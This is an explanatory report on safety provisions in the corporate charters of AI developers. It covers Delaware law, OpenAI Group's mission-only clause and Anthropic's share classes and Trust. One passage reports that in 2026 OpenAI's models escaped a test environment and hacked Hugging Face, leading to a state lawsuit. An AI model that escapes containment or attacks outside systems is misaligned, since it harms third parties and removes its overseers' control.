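# Safety provisions in the corporate charters of AI developers: how they are written and how well they have worked

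## What is a corporate charter, and what can be written into it?

A corporate charter is the document that founders file with a state to create a company. In Delaware it is formally called the certificate of incorporation. It sets out the company's purpose, the kinds of shares it may issue and the votes that go with them. Unusually, a few developers of advanced artificial intelligence have also used their charters to commit the company to safety, even where that may cost its investors money. The main cases are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both are Delaware corporations.

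In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped to design Anthropic's arrangement, explain the motive for it. The founders expected AI to become immensely powerful, and saw that laws and norms did not yet constrain its developers as they constrain other powerful industries. They also thought that a company could lead on safety only if it led commercially. They wanted a legal design that would bind the company to its mission and still let investors profit.

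Developers have tried three kinds of provision: a stated purpose, special voting rights, and an oversight body with a say in safety decisions. How well each works depends on ordinary company law.

### Who owns, who directs and who manages

Stockholders elect a company's directors but do not run the company themselves. Under section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". The Delaware Supreme Court has called this a "cardinal precept" of the state's company law, as quoted on the case-law site Midpage. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director, with or without cause. The board hires and fires the chief executive and the other officers, who manage the company from day to day, so the chief executive ultimately answers to whoever elects the board.

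OpenAI began as a nonprofit corporation, which has no stockholders. Its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's registry of charities, has the founding documents attached. The certificate of December 2015 has eight short articles, one of which rules out capital stock. The bylaws, which are longer and set internal rules on meetings, officers and committees, make the sitting directors the corporation's only members. Only members can elect and remove directors, so the board controlled who sat on it.

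Directors owe fiduciary duties, the legal duties of people who act on behalf of others. Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, describes two. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders, not for themselves, and forbids them to make the company break the law for profit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide and to read management's materials critically. Courts find a breach of the duty of care only where directors were grossly negligent. A charter may excuse directors from paying damages for such a breach, but not for disloyalty.

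The business judgment rule limits how courts enforce these duties. A court will not second-guess a board's decision, however badly it turned out, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest and the board acted with care and in good faith.

The rule can protect a board that releases a risky AI model as well as one that holds back a lucrative model. If the directors studied the test results before approving a release and had nothing personal to gain, a stockholder who sues them over resulting harm will probably lose. Directors who delay a release have the same protection if they can tie the delay to the good of the company and its stockholders. That condition is a weakness for safety because directors of an ordinary Delaware company must look for the lawful and ethical course that serves stockholders best. They can promote safety as a way to serve stockholders, but they can't easily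 justify sacrificing stockholders' interests for it.

### What Delaware law allows in a charter

Section 102 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lists what every charter must contain and what it may contain. The most useful item for a drafter with a safety aim is section 102(b)(1), which permits terms on how the company is run and terms that define or limit what the company, its directors or its stockholders may do. The only condition is that these terms not be contrary to Delaware law.

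Under section 102(a)(3), a charter must state a purpose, but it can simply say that the company may do anything lawful, as charters typically do. OpenAI's 2015 certificate was narrower. It gave the corporation the specific purpose of funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology that "will benefit the public", and declared that it was not organized for anyone's private gain. The word "safe" appears in the description of activities on the California form but not in the certificate, which is the document that governs the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, gives that benefit as "responsible development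 and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

A purpose of this sort specifies what directors should weigh but lets them decide how to balance it. OpenAI's current charter is stricter on safety and security. In October 2025 the company reorganized its business as OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation controlled by the original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set the state's terms for the change, describes a charter provision under which directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and may not consider stockholders' financial interests. Delaware's Attorney General secured the same commitment, according to Delaware News (2025).

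Section 151(a), in the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, is the legal basis for special voting rights. It allows a company to issue several classes of stock, and the company's charter may give each class full, limited or no voting rights. Under section 141(d), a charter may also let the holders of one class elect one or more directors by themselves. Only that class can then remove those directors without cause, under section 141(k).

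A charter could, for example, create a million ordinary shares and one special share whose holder elects three of the five directors. An investor who bought all the ordinary shares would choose only two directors and could not dismiss the other three without cause. The special share need not carry any right to profits. Anthropic's Class T stock works this way. It is held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees can elect a majority of the board. At OpenAI Group, the Foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N, which carries the power to appoint the directors.

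Section 141(d) also lets a charter give some directors more votes than others, though this option gets less attention. Two directors responsible for safety, with three votes each, would outvote four colleagues with one vote each.

The simplest form of oversight body is a board committee. Section 141(c) lets directors create one and delegate most of their powers to it. A body outside the board is harder to set up because section 141(a) requires the board to manage the company. But that section makes an exception for whatever is "otherwise provided in this chapter or in its certificate of incorporation", so a charter may give some of the board's powers to other people. Section 102(d) also lets most charter provisions depend on outside facts, including a decision by "any person or body", so in principle a charter could forbid a release until a named outside evaluator had approved it.

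For a time it seemed risky to put such a veto anywhere except the charter. In 2024 a Delaware court considered an agreement that required a company to get its founder's approval before committing to a range of major transactions. The court held that such a term might be valid in a commercial contract, but that it violated section 141(a) in an agreement about governance. The legislature has since changed the law, and section 122(18), in the Delaware Code's *Powers* subchapter, now lets a company promise a stockholder that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with the consent of a named person or body. Such a contract still cannot override the charter.

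None of these provisions is permanent. Section 242, in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, lets a company change even its purposes, normally by a board resolution and a majority vote of the stock, with a separate vote for any class whose special rights would be harmed.

### Where a safety commitment can sit

The charter is one of six places for a promise about safety. From the highest in rank to the lowest, they are:

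| Place | Who can change it | Who can sue over it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Whoever the statute allows, often a state official |
| Charter | The board and the stockholders, acting together | Stockholders, the company itself, and in some cases the state attorney general |
| Bylaws | The stockholders, and the directors too if the charter permits | Mainly stockholders |
| Contract | The parties, by agreement | The other party |
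| Board committee's mandate | The board that set up the committee | Nobody directly; a stockholder would have to show that directors breached their duties |
| Published policy | The company, whenever it likes | Nobody for the breach alone; a state, if the policy misled the public or a statute gives it force |

Only state law, the charter and the bylaws are strictly ranked. A charter provision that conflicts with state law is invalid, and under section 109 so is a bylaw that conflicts with the charter. The charter also has the advantage of binding people who never negotiated it, because later buyers take their stock on the terms already in place, as the law-school text on Open Casebook explains. Disputes over charters and bylaws can go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, but only a narrow group can bring them. If a company exceeds its powers, section 124 provides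 for proceedings by stockholders, by the company against its own officers and directors, and by the Attorney General. It does not list users of the product or members of the public.

A contract ranks below the charter, but it can be harder to escape than a bylaw because the other party has to agree to release the company. California's memorandum with OpenAI, for example, ends only if both parties consent in writing, and disputes under it go to a court in San Francisco. However, the other party may choose not to enforce a contract, and outsiders may never see its terms.

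The power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, is spread over several of these places. The committee has authority to halt the release of a model. The California Attorney General traced that authority to a written resolution of the nonprofit's board from September 2024, and provided for a separate contract to give the committee an effective right of approval over the for-profit company's safety decisions. The mission-only clause is in the for-profit company's charter. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, was still asking OpenAI in September 2026 to publish the resolution and the relevant contract language. Without them, outsiders cannot tell exactly what the committee may block.

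The same group found that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 leaves out a commitment in its older Preparedness Framework to stop further development of a model that reaches "critical" capability in fields such as cyberattack. OpenAI wrote the newer framework to comply with European rules and with SB 53, a California law on AI safety. OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks this framework, while the older one, which contains the stronger promise, has weaker legal backing.

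### One promise in three documents

Suppose a developer has promised "no release without a safety review", and its chief executive releases a model with no review at all.

If the promise was only in a published policy, the release is valid, stockholders have no right to enforce the policy, and the company can rewrite it immediately. The legal danger is that a state may argue that the company deceived the public. California made that kind of argument when it sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in November 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) lists deceptive safety claims among the accusations. A state can use such a suit to punish the company for misleading the public, but the suit does not make the policy binding.

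If the promise was in a contract with a large investor, that investor can sue for breach, and might get a court order if it acts before the launch. After the launch, it would probably have to prove a loss, which is difficult if its shares went up when the model came out. The investor can also waive the promise, before or after the launch, without asking anyone else.

If the promise was in the charter, any stockholder, however small their holding, can ask the Court of Chancery to stop the release. Directors who knowingly allowed the breach are in a worse position than in the other two cases, because the duty of loyalty requires them to keep the company within its charter, and no liability shield covers disloyalty. The company cannot drop the promise without amending the charter. But customers who have already bought access would probably keep it, since section 124 does not void a transaction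 merely because the company lacked the power to enter into it. The wording also matters. A hasty review is still "a safety review", and the business judgment rule would protect a disinterested board that thought it good enough. A drafter who wants a stricter requirement has to name the reviewer and make the release depend on the reviewer's consent.

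## What does a safety purpose in the charter oblige directors to do?

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are public benefit corporations (PBCs), so their directors' duties start from the *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter of the Delaware Code. Under that law, directors must take a safety purpose into account, but they decide how much weight to give it. OpenAI Group's charter adds a stricter rule for safety and security, the mission-only clause.

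### The duty to balance

Under section 362, a PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter's statement of purpose. The benefit can be "a positive effect (or reduction of negative effects)" on any group, community or interest other than the stockholders as such, so preventing accidents and misuse qualifies.

Section 365(a) requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit stated in the charter. It does not rank the three or set a minimum for any of them, so a board can claim to have balanced them whether it spends 10% or 1% of its budget on safety research.

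Section 365(b) makes directors' balancing decisions hard to challenge. Directors satisfy their fiduciary duties if they were informed and disinterested, and the decision was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A stockholder who challenges an informed, disinterested decision must therefore show that no sensible person could have approved it. Under the same subsection, directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries, so a charter's promise to benefit humanity does not give members of the public a claim against the board.

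Section 365(c) protects directors' own money. Owning company stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over how to balance, so a founder with billions of dollars in shares can usually still count as disinterested when voting to release a lucrative model. If directors have no conflict, their failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules on damages and on reimbursing directors' legal costs. A charter's liability shield can therefore cover that failure, so directors who neglect the public benefit will seldom pay for it personally. This protection applies "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides", so a founder who wanted directors to risk their own money when they ignored safety could write that into the charter.

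Section 366 requires a PBC to send its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must give the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about its progress under those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board chooses both the objectives and the standards. The company need not publish the statement or have an outsider certify it, unless its charter or bylaws require it to.

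OpenAI Group must publish a report on its mission at least once a year under the memorandum with the California Attorney General. This is a special condition for OpenAI Group, though *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* describes an annual public report as something every PBC owes. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no such report from OpenAI, though the first was not yet overdue. Anthropic published its own report in 2026 and promised to publish one annually.

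The statute removes the main legal obstacle for a board that wants to spend on safety, which is the ordinary director's duty to justify such spending by its value to stockholders. But it also allows a board that does not want to spend on safety to hear from its safety staff, record a discussion and carry on as before. The people most likely to object have no right to sue, because only stockholders with a large enough holding can challenge how the board balances safety against stockholders' interests.

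### The wording of the purposes

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, compared copies of Anthropic's charter that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from Delaware. In 2021 the charter's stated benefit was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions, up to 2024, replaced the second phrase with "the long term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) shows the company still had that aim in October 2026, when it filed to go public.

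The 2021 wording closely follows section 362, whose list of possible benefits includes cultural and technological ones. Directors could also satisfy it more easily by developing more capable models, since these are arguably technological improvements in themselves. The later text gives directors a clearer reason to accept an immediate loss to reduce a later danger. Neither version contains the word "safe", so a safety argument has to rest on the word "responsibly" and on what benefits humanity.

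Anthropic takes that benefit to include much more than safety. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures the company against five "pillars". Two concern safety: solving its technical problems, and making safe practice universal with the backing of law. The other three are democracy and global stability, prosperity, and sharing AI's benefits widely. A director could therefore delay a safety measure for the sake of another part of the same purpose, without mentioning profit.

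OpenAI's purpose has changed more. The 2015 certificate referred to funding AI research and distributing technology for the public benefit. Ten years later, the nonprofit's stated purpose was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means AI that can match people at most kinds of work. The California memorandum requires OpenAI Group to have the identical mission.

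The verb in a purpose clause affects which decisions directors can justify. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI, so a board that decided to stop developing it altogether would struggle to fit that decision to the text. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure a good outcome, whoever builds the technology. The OpenAI Charter, the company's public statement of principles, includes a pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and start helping it. The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish those principles as its guide to carrying out the mission. But the pledge is not in the certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) concludes that it therefore does not legally bind the company.

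Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, is more concerned that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission. On earlier tax forms, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The form covering 2024 has only the sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. He takes the change as a sign that profit now ranks above safety, and expects it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it.

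The tax form is weak evidence for this because it does not set directors' duties, and the nonprofit's articles already had the shorter wording before OpenAI filed the form. The change from the agreement that governed OpenAI's previous for-profit company is more important. Under that agreement, quoted in a letter that Not For Private Gain (2025) sent to the two attorneys general, the company existed so that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity", and its duty to the mission and to the OpenAI Charter took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". OpenAI Group's purpose omits the word "safe", and the general priority over profit is gone too.

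Safety may still be implicit in the mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology". Delaware's Attorney General represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, so this reading would carry some weight in a dispute, though a court would not have to adopt it.

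A judge could apply language this broad in flagrant cases. A board that refused to look at any evidence of danger would not have made an informed decision. If OpenAI Group's directors reserved AGI for a handful of rich customers, a court could hold them to the word "all". A court might also use a company's own published testing rules to give "responsibly" some specific meaning, if a plaintiff could show that the board had knowingly ignored those rules.

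Ordinary disputes are harder. Suppose a new model is very good at finding security flaws. Anthropic's report says defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. One board might release the new model to help defenders, while another might withhold it because attackers would want it too. Both could honestly say they were acting for humanity's long-term benefit, and a judge would have no legal test for choosing between them. There is also little precedent. When Not For Private Gain wrote its letter in May 2025, more than a decade after Delaware's PBC law took effect, it knew of no reported case in which stockholders had enforced a Delaware PBC's public benefit.

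### OpenAI's mission-only clause

Under the mission-only clause, directors may consider only the mission, rather than balancing interests, when they decide one category of question, "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". According to item 8 of the California memorandum, they may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest" in these decisions.

The last few words also limit how directors may consider the interests of people other than stockholders. A PBC's directors normally have to weigh the interests of people the company materially affects, such as employees, customers and business partners. On a safety question, OpenAI Group's directors may count those interests only as part of the benefit to humanity. They should therefore set aside a partner's launch date or the value of employees' shares, as well as stockholders' returns.

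The clause also addresses a problem that the power to appoint directors does not solve. Not For Private Gain's letter pointed out that directors elected by the nonprofit have the same duty to balance as those elected by investors. A director elected by the nonprofit might conclude that profit should prevail, and a replacement would have the same duty. Section 365 lets directors give the mission more weight, so the letter overstates the problem when it suggests that the duty might require them to choose profit. But they could still choose it. The clause excludes stockholders' returns from the decision, whoever elected the director.

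Its legal basis, according to the memorandum, is section 141(a), which lets a charter depart from the usual rule on how a board manages the company. A stockholder could argue that a charter cannot forbid directors to consider an interest that the statute requires them to weigh, since section 365(a) requires a PBC's directors to balance interests and section 361 gives the PBC rules priority where they differ from the rest of the corporate code. OpenAI could answer that section 365(a) concerns the management of the business as a whole, and that a company can balance interests overall while setting a special rule for some decisions. OpenAI's reading seems better, but the statute does not settle the question.

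A more immediate weakness is that "safety and security issues" has no public definition. The memorandum specifies only that the phrase includes everything members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role, and the full terms of the committee's authority are unpublished. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had still not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase.

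Whether to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is surely a safety issue. It is less clear whether a military contract is one, or a price cut that brings millions of new users to a model with known faults. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the clause does not expressly cover lobbying, where a company may have a financial reason to oppose a safety law. The clause applies only to safety issues, and OpenAI will initially decide which decisions qualify. If directors treat a question as commercial, they go back to balancing stockholders' returns against other interests.

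The clause also names directors and committee members, not staff. Not For Private Gain's letter had asked for a charter that required officers to put the mission first as well. The difference became important in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The group later rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the clause. But the decisions it was worried about, such as how to supervise the models and how soon to resume testing, were by its own account made by employees. To prove a breach, someone would probably have to show that directors took money into account when they decided such a matter themselves or neglected to oversee it.

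The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the incident, accuses OpenAI of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which is close to what the clause was written to prevent. But the state sued under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, which do not require it to prove what directors had in mind.

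A breach is hard to prove because the clause restricts directors' reasons for a decision but leaves the decision to them. Directors may not favor a release because it would raise the share price, but they could argue that early revenue pays for safety research, or that a careful company must stay ahead of careless ones. Anthropic's founders made much the same argument for combining safety with commercial success. Such arguments are, at least on their face, about the mission, and a director can sincerely believe them. Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement therefore urged the attorneys general to require a written record, made at the time, of how the committee reached its important decisions.

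### A release in numbers

Suppose a board must choose between releasing a model now and waiting three months to fix a weakness. Releasing it now would bring in an extra $1 billion in profit and give users $1 billion in benefits from having the model sooner. But doing so would also create a 1 in 2,000 chance that someone exploits the weakness and causes a disaster, which would do $3 trillion of harm to the public and cost the stockholders $600 billion.

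Multiplying each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of $1.5 billion for the public and $0.3 billion for the stockholders. On average, an early release leaves stockholders $0.7 billion better off. It leaves everyone else $0.5 billion worse off, because the users' $1 billion gain is smaller than the public's $1.5 billion expected loss. The net result is a small gain of $0.2 billion.

| Rule | Directors must | They may | They may not |
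|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Inform themselves, obey the law and seek the stockholders' good | Release now, or wait if they think that waiting serves stockholders | Give up $0.7 billion of stockholder value purely to protect the public |
| PBC | Weigh the stockholders, the people affected and the stated benefit | Release now or wait | Leave the risk to the public out of account |
| Mission-only clause | Decide by the mission alone | Wait, or release now if they honestly judge that better for humanity | Count the stockholders' $0.7 billion |

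The board of an ordinary corporation has more freedom than the table suggests. Directors who want to wait can say that a $600 billion loss would ruin the company, and a court would probably accept that as a reason concerned with stockholders. But unlike the directors of a PBC, they can't safely record in the minutes that they chose to wait even though it was bad for stockholders.

A PBC board could defend either choice. Directors who simply add up the figures will release the model, and those who give extra weight to catastrophes will wait. Section 365(b) protects both groups if they were informed and disinterested.

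Under the mission-only clause, a director who accepts these figures has no permissible reason to release now, because releasing early would be a net loss to humanity. But this result depends heavily on the 1 in 2,000 chance of disaster. At 1 in 4,000, the expected harm to the public would be $0.75 billion, less than the users' gain, and the same director could vote to release.

For a board that adds up the costs and benefits, the clause changes the answer only if the chance of disaster lies between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 1,800. If the chance is lower, a release benefits humanity even without counting profit, and if it is higher, waiting is better even with profit included. Nobody can estimate the risk of a new kind of disaster that precisely, and directors who want to release a model can often find a defensible estimate that lets them. The clause would make a larger difference to a board that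 would otherwise give stockholders' returns more weight than the public's losses.

### Legal cover and investor pressure

Commentators disagree about whether purpose clauses change what companies do. Skeptics think they mainly give legal cover to directors who already want to act on the purpose. Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who wrote a book on PBCs, signed the Not For Private Gain letter that called the obligation "toothless in practice". Morley and colleagues, who advised Anthropic, are far more hopeful about the company's structure, but they too write that the PBC form "allows" a board to pursue its mission alongside profit. They presented the trust that elects directors as Anthropic's main innovation. If the purpose clause were enough on its own, the company would have had less need to decide so carefully who sits on the board.

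OpenAI's *Our structure* makes the stronger claim that a PBC, unlike a conventional corporation, "is required to advance its stated mission". This is only loosely true, because the statute requires directors to balance the mission against other interests and protects almost any balance they reach after consideration.

The reply to the skeptics is that legal protection becomes valuable when investors put pressure on directors. In the example above, stockholders who lost $0.7 billion could threaten to sue. Directors of an ordinary company would have to defend the delay as good for the stockholders, and nervous directors might give in before the case reached a judge. A PBC's lawyers can tell its directors that the law expressly allows them to consider the danger to the public. Investors in a PBC also have less reason to feel misled. Anthropic's share prospectus, for example, explains the duty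 to balance on its first page.

The mission-only clause gives directors an even stronger answer to investors. If a charter merely allows directors to put safety first, investors can keep trying to persuade them not to. OpenAI Group's directors can reply that on safety matters their charter forbids them to consider investors' returns. This could help a board resist investors if it already wanted to, even if nobody ever enforced the clause in court.

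Investors can also put pressure on directors without suing, by attaching conditions to their money. Ebrahim recounts that in late 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on the condition that the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit business. At the time, the governing agreement of OpenAI's for-profit company still placed the mission above profit in every decision, which is a stronger commitment than either the PBC statute or the mission-only clause. Protection from lawsuits would not have helped a board that needed the money, because the investors did not have to challenge that commitment in court.

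A company that sells shares to the public also has reason to reassure buyers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Anthropic was playing down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is a poor guide to how directors will vote, since lawyers write it with investors and future lawsuits in mind. But if Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic felt some pressure to look like a normal company even though its charter allows it not to be one.

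## How do Anthropic's share classes divide control of its board?

Directors of a public benefit corporation have wide freedom to weigh safety against profit, so it matters a great deal who elects them. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Investors who bought stock when the company listed in November 2026 can vote for the other three. But the company's co-founders own a special share with just over half of the general vote, so they decide those three seats as long as most of the founders agree.

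The Trust's majority is not fully secure, because a committee of the board can reject the Trust's choice for one of its four seats and let employees decide.

### The five classes of stock

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus describes five classes of common stock. Classes A and N carry a claim on the company's profits, while classes T, F and E carry only voting rights.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
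|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders, among others | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC | General matters, with 50.1% of the total vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

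Only Class A stock is on sale to the public. The prospectus warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026).

Anthropic's largest suppliers cannot vote in its board elections because their stock is Class N. Amazon and Google, which both hold Class N, own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company's stock, according to final prospectus figures cited in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale alongside the listing. Several of these companies earn money when Anthropic buys more chips and computing capacity, so if they had votes, they could press it to grow faster than its safety work allows.

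They still have influence through their contracts. Zinner notes that these set when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent, but he adds that no supplier is known to have used such rights to pressure the company. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A target like that gives Anthropic a reason to release models on schedule, regardless of who elects its board.

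A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake on the market, the buyers would get votes that Amazon never had. The company's Public Benefit Fund holds another 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of Anthropic's stock, according to Lichtenberg. These shares have no votes either, so the fund does not give management more influence over elections.

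Class T is a single share. The Trust owned 1,000 Class T shares until September 2026, when the company merged them into one. The share does not expire and has no vote on general matters.

Employees receive the new Class E shares, which carry no claim on profits. Rijo found that employees lose the shares if they go to work for a competitor. The shares are mainly used to vote on one of the Trust's seats.

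### How the founders' share works

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked its shareholders in September 2026 to approve a special class of stock for the founders. The resulting Class F stock is a single share owned by Founder LLC, a private company. Its members are Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, its president; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since its founding and whom the company has called a co-founder, is not a member. According to a prospectus footnote cited in Dina's *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (2026), he will have no part in deciding how the share is voted.

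The founders' share has no fixed number of votes. It carries however many it takes to make up 50.1% of the total. If all the other shares carry V votes and the founders' share carries F, then:

F / (F + V) = 0.501, so F = (0.501 / 0.499) × V ≈ 1.004V

The founders keep 50.1% of the votes however much stock Anthropic issues. With 10 billion Class A shares, for example, the founders' share would carry about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic then sold another 2 billion Class A shares, the founders' share would carry about 12.05 billion.

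In practice, the founders' majority is larger, because the 50.1% is measured against all existing votes and many small investors never vote. If only 80% of the Class A votes were cast, the founders would have 1.004 / 1.804, or nearly 56%, of the votes cast. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. If there were 10 billion Class A shares, these holdings would raise the founders' portion of all votes from 50.1% to about 58.5%.

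Technology founders more often keep control through shares with ten votes each, but that would have worked poorly for Anthropic's founders, because each has pledged to give away 80% of their stock. If the founders' 1.68 billion shares carried ten votes each and the other 8.32 billion carried one, the founders would start with 67% of the vote. After they gave away 80% of their shares, and those shares dropped to one vote each, they would have 26%. Class F separates control from ownership altogether. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still keep a say over the controlling vote.

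A majority of the continuing founders decides how to vote the 50.1% share. While all seven remain, any four can control the whole share, and the three who disagree cannot vote their part of it differently.

If the founders don't reach a majority, their share's votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a board candidate, three oppose her and one abstains, while Class A holders favor her by 60% to 40%. The founders' share also splits 60 to 40, and she wins with 60% of the total. A deadlock among the founders therefore leaves the decision to the ordinary stockholders. The founders' own Class A shares would count in that decision, and Dario Amodei might have additional votes, because Rijo found two irrevocable proxies that let him vote the stock of two charities.

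The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the LLC for 90 days. The founders may also choose to give up control ten years after the listing, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch article. Until then, departures leave fewer founders in control. If only three were left, two of them could decide how 50.1% of the votes went. The founders can name successors in a ranked list, which Dina reports is confidential.

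### Who fills the seven seats

Before the listing, ordinary common stockholders elected two directors and investors with preferred stock elected a third, according to an analysis of the charter then in force (loops 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). All three seats are now filled by the general vote, which the founders' share dominates. The founders therefore gained control of the seat that outside investors used to fill, while the Trust kept its four seats.

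In late October 2026, just before the listing, the board looked like this:

| Director | Background | Who elects the seat after the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's chief executive | General vote |
| Daniela Amodei | Anthropic's president, who chairs the board | General vote |
| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at Spark Capital, an investment firm | General vote |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The Trust |
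| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | The Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis, a drug company | The Trust |
| Vacant | Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026 | The Trust |

With one seat empty, the board has six directors, three from each side, so the Trust has no majority. Under the charter that loops read, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. If the new charter kept that rule, Dario Amodei would decide any tie between the two groups; otherwise, a tied proposal would fail.

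Directors owe their duties to the company, whoever elected them, so they need not vote in blocs. Hastings, for example, might agree with the Amodeis more often than with the trustees. The Trust's power is its ability to choose directors it has confidence in and to replace them if it loses that confidence.

### The employee check

The Trust can fill three of its seats on its own. The fourth has what 凤凰网 calls a "designated" director. The Trust must first seek approval from the board's nominating committee to fill that seat or to remove its occupant without cause (that is, without accusing the director of misconduct). If the committee refuses, the employees decide by vote. Removal for cause is not subject to this check.

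A full board has seven directors, so a majority is four votes. The general vote fills three seats, the Trust can fill three without anyone's approval, and the designated director has the deciding vote if those two groups disagree. If the committee supports the Trust's choice for that seat, the Trust has a working majority. Otherwise, the Trust has to persuade the company's staff.

Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on the nominating committee, which can start this process. Nasdaq, the exchange that lists Anthropic's stock, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The company has used the exemption to put Amodei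 on the committee, so the Trust's power allows a founder to help decide whether to challenge the Trust. She cannot start a challenge unless the committee's other members agree or its rules give her a special vote.

Employees could protect the mission if the trustees chose directors badly. Employees know the technology, and many would notice if a new director had no interest in safety. But they also work for the founders, and a delay that the Trust wanted might reduce the value of their stock, so it would be hard for them to judge a dispute over the delay impartially.

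OpenAI's employees helped restore its chief executive after the board dismissed him in 2023. 凤凰网 observes that Anthropic's structure seems to make this kind of informal power formal. The formal power is narrower, since Anthropic's employees can vote on one director when the committee asks them to but have no vote on who runs the company.

### Can the Trust stop a release?

Press accounts differ on whether the Trust can block a decision directly. A Wall Street Journal article, which appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), said the Trust could choose the board and block important decisions. The article was published on October 22, four days before Anthropic's filing became public, and complained that the Trust's rules were still secret.

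The filing contradicts the claim, at least for ordinary business. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the filing expressly denies the Trust and its trustees any authority to run the company day to day or set its strategy, though they can choose directors and give advice. The cover page of the prospectus is consistent with this, since it gives Class T no vote on general matters. Releasing a model is a management decision that the board oversees, so the Trust cannot forbid it.

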